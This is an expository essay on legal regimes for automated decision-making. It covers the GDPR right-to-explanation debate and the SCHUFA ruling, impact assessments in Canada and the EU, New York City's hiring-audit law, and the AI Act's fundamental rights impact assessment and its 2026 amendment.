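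The argument against a right to explanation in the GDPR started with the safeguards listed in Article 22, which do not include an explanation. Only recital 71 mentions one, and recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice had ruled in an earlier case that a recital may help interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The drafting history also supported the argument. The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states, suggested a recital instead, and the final text followed the Council.

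Articles 13 and 14 failed for a different reason. They require a controller to give information around the time it collects the data, before any decision exists, so the controller can only describe the system in general. That left Article 15, the right of access, which repeats the phrase about meaningful information. Wachter and colleagues argued, partly from how courts had applied the 1995 Directive, that Article 15 also covered only the system's general functioning. They called the result a limited "right to be informed".

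Their argument about recital 71 was hard to answer, but the one about Article 15 was weaker. People can use the right of access at any time, including after a refusal, so timing does not rule out an explanation of that refusal.

Selbst and Powles (2018), in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation "whether one uses the phrase or not". They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it enables data subjects to exercise their other rights. People who cannot learn why a bank refused them, for example, can hardly contest the refusal under Article 22. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining a system could be neatly separated from explaining its decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, someone who understood it well could work out their own result.

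Regulators took a position between the two camps. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, quoted by Oxford Law Blogs (2018), asked companies to find simple ways to tell people "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in reaching a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and Mittelstadt, with the computer scientist Chris Russell, still denied that a binding right existed but suggested a practical compromise. A lender could tell an applicant what would have changed the result, for instance that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €4,000 more, without revealing how the model worked.

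### What the Court of Justice decided

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in outline and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It added that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision. If that was right, nobody owed the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

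In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects, a point on which member states had disagreed under the 1995 Directive. After this judgment, a hospital whose booking clerks nearly always follow their software's predictions can be less confident that involving the clerks keeps it outside Article 22, at least where losing an appointment would seriously affect the patient.

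The court ruled directly on the right to explanation in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Article 15 gives people in this position a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The credit agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to say how much different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against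 the person's right.

Selbst and Powles had therefore been right about the outcome. But the court relied mainly on the right of access, so Wachter and colleagues had also been right that Article 22 alone was a poor foundation. The right to explanation remains narrow because it applies only to the kind of decision that Article 22 covers. If a human official refused someone's application with only modest help from software, the judgment does little for that person.

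### The case against relying on individuals

The Austrian customer won in a national court in 2019 but was still trying to have the ruling enforced when the case reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Few people would go to that trouble over a €10 phone contract. Edwards and Veale (2018) had warned of this problem in *Enslaving the Algorithm* while others were still debating recital 71. They took a middle view of the legal texts, finding them too unclear to guarantee an explanation. Their main objection was that explanation wrongly leaves the work to the person affected and usually comes too late.

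Edwards and Veale drew on experience with existing data protection rights. Anyone in the EU can ask an organisation for a copy of their data, but they observed that few ordinary people do, and that journalists and insiders who know how a company organises its data benefit most. Legal aid was scarce, class actions were mostly unavailable in Europe, and data protection authorities lacked money and technical staff. Even a person who obtained an explanation might be unable to use it. Most algorithmic bias is inadvertent, so no line of code or weighting proves it, and it may appear only when somebody compares results for thousands of people.

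At the hospital, a patient might learn that the software predicted a missed appointment because the patient had missed two before and lived far away. That explanation would be true, but it would not reveal that clerks were double-booking everyone from districts with poor bus service. By the time somebody noticed the pattern, many patients would already have lost their slots.

Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency fallacy", in which a right gives the illusion of a remedy but improves nothing. They compared it with online consent, which had once protected people but had become a formality that validated whatever the company wanted to do. The GDPR also doesn't cover systems that process no personal data. A self-driving car, for example, may kill a pedestrian after processing only data about traffic and road conditions. In an earlier and longer article, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, they wrote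 that the explanations computer scientists knew how to produce might not be the kind the law called for.

A 2016 French law gave people a right to explanation that Edwards and Veale preferred to the GDPR's, although it did not apply to companies. It covered decisions by public bodies even when software only assisted an official. On request, the administration had to disclose how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where the data came from, which parameters it applied and how they were weighted in that person's case, and what operations it performed.

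They put more hope in duties that apply before a system goes into use: the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the GDPR's requirement that controllers build data protection into the design of their systems. In draft guidance, the regulators listed warning signs, such as scoring people, using sensitive data or monitoring people systematically, and normally expected a DPIA if two were present. Most consequential uses of machine learning on people would meet that test.

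The DPIA had a gap on discrimination. Early drafts of the GDPR would have required an assessment wherever processing risked embedding or reinforcing discrimination, but lawmakers moved this provision to the recitals, as they had done with explanation. Edwards and Veale suggested combining DPIAs with the equality impact assessments that British public bodies already used. They also wanted charities and campaign groups to bring complaints on their own initiative, which Article 80 of the GDPR allows member states to permit. They were less hopeful about voluntary certification, which the GDPR also introduced, because American privacy seal programs had depended on their members' fees and had seldom punished those members.

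### The turn to impact assessment

In October 2018 the international conference of data protection authorities met in Brussels and adopted a *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence*, drafted by the French, Italian and EU-level authorities. It set out six principles, among them fairness, accountability, transparency and the reduction of unlawful bias. It also asked developers to assess and document the expected effects on individuals and society at the start of an AI project and again as the system changed. Most DPIAs did not cover effects on society. The declaration was not binding, but it shows that regulators were claiming AI as part of their field several years before the EU had an AI law. The conference also created a permanent working group to continue the work.

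American researchers arrived at impact assessment by another route. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Dillon Reisman and three colleagues. An algorithmic impact assessment examines what an automated system may do to people, whether or not personal data are the concern. The institute addressed its proposal to public agencies, which were buying software to allocate police patrols, school places and welfare, often without telling anyone. An agency would have to:

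- publish its definition of an automated decision system and a list of the systems it used or planned to buy;
- assess each system for effects on fairness, justice and bias in the communities concerned;
- give outside researchers a way to examine the system over time;
- invite public comments before acquiring it;
- let people challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

The AI Now researchers cited privacy and data protection assessments among their models, but their emphasis on public notice and comment came from environmental law. They wanted to restore the public role that had mostly disappeared when companies took up privacy assessments. Others started from civil rights. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treated algorithmic bias as a new kind of civil rights problem. Since American legislators seemed unwilling to act, Katyal proposed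 that companies write "human impact statements" and codes of conduct, and that the law protect whistleblowers who exposed what companies concealed as trade secrets.

Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, two law professors, argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021) that Europe already had most of what the Americans were asking for. In their interpretation, the data protection impact assessment connects the GDPR's two ways of governing algorithms, individual rights and internal duties. A bank that assesses its scoring system properly has to work out what the system is for, how it might harm people and how it treats different groups. It can then use that work to explain the system to the public, its effects to the groups concerned, and a decision to an individual applicant. This also answers part of Edwards and Veale's objection, because the controller investigates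 the system before anybody has to ask.

Kaminski and Malgieri admitted that the DPIA fell short as an algorithmic impact assessment because it did not guarantee publication or consultation with the people affected. They urged regulators and companies to fix both problems. EU lawmakers later wrote a separate fundamental rights impact assessment into the AI Act.

In practice, DPIAs also did little to address fairness. Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021), in *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, searched the official guidance for the fairness principle, which many lawyers consider the foundation of data protection law. They found no reference to it in the European authorities' joint guidance on DPIAs, the French regulator's method or the British regulator's template, though some other British guidance mentioned it in passing. A privacy officer who followed these documents carefully could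 therefore finish a DPIA on a scoring system without asking whether the system treated groups fairly. Adding a statistical test for fairness would not solve the problem by itself, because there are many such tests, the right one depends on the context, and the controller would choose which to use.

### How Canada's questionnaire works

Canada was the first country to make algorithmic impact assessment compulsory across its national government. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019. A department that wants software to make or support an administrative decision, such as granting a benefit or a visa, must complete an online questionnaire before the system goes into operation, and must publish the results. The directive does not cover companies or national security systems. The new assessment supplements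 the privacy profession's older tool, the privacy impact assessment, which departments may still have to complete separately.

The questionnaire has two parts. The first measures risk, with mostly multiple-choice questions about the project, the algorithm, the data, the decision and its effects. Each answer earns points, which add up to the raw impact score. For example, an effect that officials can easily reverse scores one point, and an irreversible one scores four. The second part measures mitigation, with questions about consultation, data quality, privacy and arrangements for appeal. By 2024 the form had 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions.

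The tool then compares the mitigation score with the highest one possible. If the department has less than 80% of the available mitigation points, its raw impact score stands. At 80% or more, the tool takes 15% off. The result, as a percentage of the maximum impact score, puts the system at one of four levels. The main requirements in the directive as first issued were these:

| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may decide | Explanation of a refusal | Outside review | Approval |
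|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Software alone | General information, such as a web page | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Software alone | On request | One form of expert review | None |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | With every refusal | One form of expert review | Head of the department |
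| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A person makes the final decision | With every refusal | Two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Treasury Board |

Other duties, such as staff training and backup plans, increase with the level. Some duties apply to every system, including testing the data for unintended bias before launch and monitoring the results afterwards.

Suppose a department plans to use software to refuse claims for a disability benefit. Its answers on the assessment form give a raw score of 110 out of a maximum of 200 impact points, or 55%, which puts the system at Level III. With 79% of the mitigation points, the system stays at that level. With 80%, the score is reduced by 15% to 93.5, or about 47%, and the system drops to Level II. The department then no longer needs its head's approval or a person to make the final decision, and it has to give claimants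 an explanation only if they ask for one.

This design rewards departments for taking precautions, and a fixed scale makes it harder to play down a dangerous project in vague prose. But the officials who want the software can lower its level through their own answers about mitigation. The main check on them is publication, which lets outsiders read and dispute the answers.

### Evidence from a classroom

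Governments and companies adopted these forms with hardly any published evidence that they worked. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three of them with 38 university students who had some knowledge of machine learning. The forms came from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's council of chief information officers, and Microsoft. In an 80-minute online class in March 2023, the students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Half the teams assessed an AI video agent that would conduct first-round job interviews, and the other half assessed a general-purpose version that users could turn into any character. Each student answered a questionnaire before and after the exercise.

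The exercise led half of the students to pick a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent one for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. The wording of the form also affected their concerns. Five students who used Microsoft's form newly listed stereotyping as a top concern, and nobody with another form did. Several who used the American form began to worry about children because it was the only one with a question about them.

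Those numbers are small, and Johnson and Heidari did not test their statistical significance. They also had no comparison group that discussed the product for an hour without a form, so the discussion itself may have explained some of the results. The study measured opinions and could not test whether a product would have changed.

Some students could not understand how the Canadian tool reached its score. One noticed that many of its mitigation questions asked whether a procedure existed, and accepted an in-house procedure without specifying what it should contain. A department could therefore earn points for a complaints process that never helps anyone. All three forms worked badly for the general-purpose agent because they asked about its intended use, which the teams could not name since users would decide it. The interview agent did have a purpose that the teams could examine.

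### Completed assessments

Researchers rarely see real DPIAs, but courts and regulators have examined a few. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London considered South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. A lower court had found the force's DPIA adequate, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the DPIA had not properly assessed the resulting risks to people's rights.

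The court also found that the police had breached the equality duty on British public bodies, because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or members of ethnic minorities. The DPIA had done nothing to prevent this failure, and the question about bias came from civil rights law. The case supports Edwards and Veale's suggestion that public bodies should combine the two kinds of assessment.

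In 2023, Britain's data protection authority examined Snap's DPIA for My AI, a chatbot the company had added to Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers. The authority issued a preliminary enforcement notice because it thought Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to children. It accepted the fifth version of the assessment and closed the case in May 2024. The case shows that regulators can make a company write a better DPIA. But DPIAs are meant to influence design, and Snap produced an acceptable one only after it had released My AI to all British users in the spring of 2023.

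Canada's assessments are easier to find, but there are few of them. In 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a register of 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried. At the time, the government's website had fewer than twenty algorithmic impact assessments. The first official register of federal AI systems, published in November 2025, had more than 400 entries. Much of the government's AI was therefore outside Canada's best-known safeguard, or at least had no published assessment. Departments did not necessarily break the rules, because many of the tools do not make or support administrative decisions and some are older than the directive.

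### New York's audit law

The best data on whether organisations obey a rule of this kind come from New York City, although its Local Law 144 requires an audit and disclosure rather than an impact assessment. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

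For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023, as job applicants might. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from firms that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

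The lack of published audits does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and of two firms using identical software, only one may need an audit. When Wright and colleagues contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool.

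Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (*Auditing Work*, 2024) that many tools on the market failed the 0.8 test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had reason to withhold bad results because a rejected applicant could use them in a discrimination case, and losing such a case might cost more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day.

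Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the audits themselves in *Auditing the Audits*, which covered all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Some auditors had used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in one case had generated the applicants' scores at random. Worse, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selected 40 of 100 known women, for example, and another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, depending on how many of the 50 were selected. With a men's rate of 0.5, the impact ratio would then be between 0.53 and 1.2. Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% on the milder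 assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

The city did little to enforce the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that after fourteen months, about 25 companies had audits and there had been no enforcement actions, though some employers had stopped using the tools, which may have protected a few applicants. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never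 reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended reforms.

### Why firms fill in forms

Andrew Selbst, who had defended the right to explanation with Powles, later offered a theory of how companies would respond to compulsory assessments. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) argues that only the firm knows its system well enough to assess it, so a regulator has to leave the firm a good deal of discretion. The firm then uses that discretion to pursue profit and avoid liability. Managers give the assessment to lawyers or compliance staff, whose job is to protect the company. They write cautiously, because a frank description of a serious risk could help someone sue. The engineers, meanwhile, have a launch date to meet. The firm ends up completing the document without changing the product, which is an example of the symbolic compliance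 that Edelman described in employment law.

New York's experience fits this account closely, especially the clients who paid for audits and kept them private. It's less clear how often the same thing happens with DPIAs, because so few are public. An assessment can also change a project without leaving a record, for instance when a product manager drops an idea after talking with the privacy officer.

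Selbst gave part of the best reply by distinguishing two purposes of assessments, which are to make firms reduce harm early and to produce documents that the public and legislators can learn from. A firm's self-interest damages the first purpose much more than the second. Even a defensive document records what the firm considered, which tests it ran and what alternatives it saw. Regulators who read a few hundred would know far more about the industry than they do now. Selbst also expected the requirement to work better if it built on documentation that engineers were already starting to write for their own purposes, and thought engineers' habits might change over time.

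An assessment's effect also depends partly on who reads it. In 2018 the Dutch government commissioned a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft Office, which it used on about 300,000 computers. The consultants found that the software was sending Microsoft detailed data about how officials used it, without giving them proper information or control. The government published the report and negotiated, and in 2019 Microsoft changed both the software and its contract terms. The consultants worked for a customer too large for Microsoft to ignore, rather than for Microsoft itself. Few hospitals or small firms have that bargaining power, but they could use an assessment that a larger customer had published.

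## Impact assessments in AI legislation, 2021 to 2026

When the European Commission proposed an AI law in April 2021, it modelled the law on the EU's rules for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The proposal added no new impact assessment, and only told organisations using a high-risk AI system to draw on the manufacturer's instructions when they wrote the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the GDPR already required. The European Parliament later added a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and a right to an explanation. The AI Act of 2024 is therefore a product safety law with some elements of data protection law added. In the United States, California's privacy agency wrote rules on automated decisions as an extension of privacy law, while Colorado wrote its law to prevent discrimination and then dropped the impact assessment requirement in 2026.

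### A product safety law

Since the 1980s the EU has regulated many products in the same way. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer must then show that its product meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment, before attaching the CE mark. For some of the more dangerous products, an independent testing organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment. National inspectors, known as market surveillance authorities, check products on sale and can order a recall.

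The AI Act applies this procedure to software and sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. For chatbots and AI-generated images it mainly requires disclosure. Its longest and most demanding chapter covers high-risk systems, and it leaves most other systems almost alone. (Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for the most capable models.)

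A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs outside testing under existing EU law, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, justice and elections. Software that decides who gets a bank loan is on the list. The software from earlier sections that predicts missed appointments at a private hospital probably is not, so the hospital needs a DPIA but no FRIA.

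Before a provider sells a high-risk system, it must:

1. set up a risk management process for the system's whole life, and check the quality of the training data;
2. write technical documentation and instructions for use, and make the system keep logs;
3. design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure;
4. carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark;
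5. enter most Annex III systems in an EU database.

After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for nearly all systems in Annex III, and only some biometric systems need a notified body. If the provider has followed the official European standards, the law presumes that it complies.

A privacy officer would recognise the AI Act's risk assessments and paperwork, but the similarity doesn't prove that they came from data protection law. Product law required lift manufacturers to compile technical files long before the GDPR. It puts the main burden on the manufacturer at the time of sale and judges the product against its intended purpose, whereas data protection law puts the burden on the organisation that uses the data, for as long as it uses them. A company that writes software but never handles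 its customers' data therefore has few duties under the GDPR, but it may have the most duties under the AI Act.

The Act's legal basis supports this reading. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and it based the AI Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market. It used its power over data protection for a few rules on police use of AI, such as facial recognition in public places. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law published in July 2026, cites only the internal market power.

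The same amendment moved AI in machinery from the Act's general rules for high-risk systems to the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must now add equivalent safety requirements to that law. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, objects that machinery law was not designed for harms such as worker monitoring. A manufacturer of industrial robots might reply that employment law and the GDPR already deal with those harms in factories.

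### What the Act took from data protection

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The Commission had cited much the same concern in 1992 as its reason for the EU's first rule on automated decisions.

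The worry is therefore an old one in data protection, but the remedy is different. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person refused by an automated system can often insist on human review. Article 14 of the AI Act gives that person no such right. It is an engineering requirement for the manufacturer, and the "stop" button it mentions comes from factory machinery. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to competent staff. The 2026 amendment relaxed a related duty, so organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. *AI Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), argues that untrained staff may lack the skill or confidence to challenge a system's decisions.

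Article 86, on explanations, follows the GDPR much more closely. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which is the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR. If an organisation bases such a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must, on request, clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

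This goes beyond the right that the Court of Justice recognised in 2025, because it also covers an applicant whom a human official refused with the help of software. But the article covers only uses listed in Annex III, excludes critical infrastructure, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on rules for classifying high-risk systems that do not apply until December 2027, so probably few people can use it yet.

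In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) proposed that member states make their data protection authorities the supervisors of the AI Act. The final Act gave these authorities only part of that role. For high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body with comparable independence. The EDPS supervises AI used by the EU's own institutions. By default, financial supervisors oversee AI used by banks and insurers, and the authorities that already inspect a product oversee the AI in it. Member states could choose the supervisor for much of the rest. Italy, for example, gave the main roles to its digital and cybersecurity agencies.

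Authorities that protect fundamental rights, including data protection authorities and equality bodies, can obtain documents produced under the Act. Since the 2026 amendment, they have to request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so a data protection authority can still demand a company's DPIA directly but may have to ask another regulator for the company's FRIA. EDRi expects this extra step to delay access, particularly for police and migration systems.

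The amendment itself borrowed two more elements from the GDPR, and privacy offices already have the forms for both. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which it defines in the GDPR's terms as freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Organisations may also use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in AI systems if strictly necessary, but they must then explain in their GDPR records of processing why other data would not be sufficient.

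### How the FRIA entered the Act

Civil society groups objected that the 2021 proposal imposed many obligations on the companies that built AI systems but very few on the organisations that deployed them. A manufacturer can test whether a system for detecting benefit fraud is accurate on average, but it cannot know that one city plans to use the system only in its poorest districts. In November 2021 more than a hundred groups called for a compulsory assessment by deployers.

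The Dutch government had already published a similar method, the *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment*, in 2021, after the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring algorithm. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) describes the Dutch method as an adaptation of the DPIA to a wider range of rights. It also mentions a tool from the Danish Institute for Human Rights that builds on the DPIA. The FRIA therefore derives partly from data protection practice, although its supporters also drew on the human rights assessments that some companies made of mines and supply chains.

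The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have required nearly every deployer of a high-risk system to assess its effects on fundamental rights, marginalised groups and the environment, and to write a plan to reduce the harm. A deployer that could not write such a plan would have had to refrain from using the system. Larger deployers would also have had to involve representatives of the people affected and give them six weeks to respond. More than 150 academics signed an appeal supporting this assessment. Gianclaudio Malgieri, who helped organise the appeal, had argued two years earlier that the DPIA could serve as an algorithmic impact assessment if regulators improved it.

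The member states' version had no FRIA. Business associations argued that it would duplicate the DPIA and the provider's risk management, and that deployers knew too little about how the systems worked to assess them. The compromise of December 2023 kept a reduced FRIA. Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone using AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An employer that uses AI to sort job applications usually doesn't need to carry out a FRIA. The compromise also replaced the duty to consult with a suggestion in a recital, and removed the duty to refrain.

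Narrowing the duty gave its opponents another argument. Insurance Europe's *Digital Omnibus*, a position paper from the insurers' federation, calls it hard to justify that insurers and lenders must write a fundamental rights impact assessment when other private users of high-risk AI do not. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it supports extending the duty to employers as much as abolishing it.

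### A bank's credit-scoring system under both assessments

Suppose a bank buys a scoring system from a software company and uses it on 2,000 consumer loan applications a month. The system rejects 700, approves 1,000 and refers the other 300 to loan officers with a recommendation. It uses income, debts, payment history and changes of address.

The bank needs a DPIA because it systematically evaluates people by automated means and makes decisions that seriously affect them. Pandit and Rintamäki compared the 25 high-risk uses of AI in Annex III with the GDPR and the lists that national authorities publish. They found that a DPIA was necessary for 22 of the uses and could be necessary for the other three. The bank also needs a FRIA, because credit scoring is one of the few uses that Article 27 names. *Article 27*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists the six things a FRIA must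 contain, and the table compares them with the GDPR's requirements.

| Subject | DPIA | FRIA | Can the bank reuse its answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | The processing and its purposes | The bank's procedures in which it will use the system | Mostly |
| Why it needs to | Necessity and proportionality | Not required | Only the DPIA asks |
| Time | No separate heading, though storage periods normally appear | How long and how often the bank will use the system | Partly |
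| Who may be affected | Data subjects | Categories of people and groups | Partly |
| What may go wrong | Risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms | Specific harms to those groups, in light of the provider's information | Partly |
| Human oversight | Only as a possible safeguard | How the bank carries it out, following the instructions for use | Partly |
| Response | Measures planned against the risks | What the bank will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Partly |

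The answers shared by the DPIA and the FRIA are mostly descriptive. The bank has already written down which data go into the score, what the score is for and who sees it, and can copy this into the FRIA. If it did the DPIA well, it has also described the risks of leaks, inaccurate records and unfair refusals.

The question about groups goes further, because the bank has to name the groups its refusals may harm and consider the harm to each, using whatever the software company has disclosed about the system's weaknesses. An applicant's partner and children may lose a home repair or a car because of a refusal, although the bank may hold no data about them. Recent immigrants have short credit histories, and a cautious lender may refuse nearly all of them, as in Goodman and Flaxman's simulation. People who have fled violent partners may be refused because they have changed address three times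 in a year.

The bank must then describe how its human oversight works. If loan officers depart from the system's recommendation in only 3 of 300 cases, someone should check whether they are exercising any judgment. But Article 27 requires only a description, so a bank could describe a training course and a reporting line without counting how often officers disagree with the system. The last item is a plan in case the harm happens anyway. It should include who can switch the system off and, if the system turns out to have rejected people for moving house, whether the bank will find and reconsider the earlier applicants. A DPIA can cover all this, but many contain only measures to prevent the harm.

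The FRIA is the weaker document in one respect. The GDPR requires the bank to explain why it needs a score built on address changes and whether a less intrusive method would do, but Article 27 does not. Article 27 also does not require the bank to seek advice from its data protection officer or the views of its customers. The FRIA requirement applies to the first use of the system, after which the bank must update any answers that have changed. In similar cases, the bank may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the software company's assessment. This saves work for a small lender, but a vendor in another country is unlikely to know much about the lender's customers.

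The DPIA normally stays in the bank, but the bank must always send the results of the FRIA to its market surveillance authority, on a form that the EU's AI Office must design. That authority will normally be the financial supervisor, whose staff know a great deal about credit models and perhaps less about discrimination. The bank does not need to publish either document or wait for approval. A public authority that uses high-risk AI must put summaries of both assessments in the EU database, although the public cannot see the entries for policing and migration.

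The FRIA thus revives the compulsory notification that the EU dropped from data protection law in 2016, but for a smaller number of riskier systems. Because supervisors will receive fewer forms, they might have time to read them. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a list of breaches, but the list omits Article 27, so the penalty for ignoring the duty is uncertain and depends mostly on national law.

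The bank might also avoid the FRIA by using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for credit scores. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on the European Commission's proposal from 19 November 2025* points out that Commission guidelines class the method as "basic data processing", which falls outside the definition of AI. The committee finds it unclear whether this exclusion holds when a bank uses the method for scoring. If it does, two banks could refuse the same applicants for the same reasons and only one would need a FRIA, though both would need a DPIA because the GDPR applies to any automated evaluation of this kind, whatever the software.

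### The 2026 amendment

The Commission proposed to amend the AI Act in November 2025, nine months before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. European standards were late, and many member states had not appointed their authorities. The proposal did not change Article 27, but Insurance Europe used the opportunity to ask legislators to abolish the FRIA, or else to require it only where an organisation had not done a DPIA. Since lenders and insurers nearly always need a DPIA, the second option would have exempted them in nearly all cases too. Failing both, Insurance Europe suggested merging the two assessments into a single process and document.

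The German Banking Industry Committee was more moderate, asking for closer coordination between the two assessments rather than abolition. It argued that they share a goal but differ in content and method, so two departments of one bank might do the same work and reach contradictory conclusions about which rights were at risk. Campaigners also acknowledge this practical problem, and a bank could solve much of it without a change in the law by making one office responsible for both documents.

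In January 2026 the regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported the package's aim of making the Act easier to apply, provided that simplification did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, noted that reopening the text risked upsetting the fragile compromise of 2023.

The change to Article 27 came from Parliament. The negotiators' four-column table of May 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows that Parliament wanted to require deployers to include cross-references to their DPIA, or the relevant parts of it, wherever the DPIA already met a FRIA requirement. The final agreement made this optional by changing "shall" to "may", and it requires the AI Office to allow for the cross-references in its form.

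The original Article 27(4) provided that in such cases the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA. Lawyers could read that as permission to write a short supplement and leave the rest in the DPIA. Under the new text, the deployer still has to conduct a FRIA with all six elements but may fill in some of them by referring to the DPIA. The new wording is arguably clearer about which document must be complete. However, Article 27 does not expressly require the deployer to send the DPIA along with the form, so a supervisor that wants to read the sections cited may have to request them.

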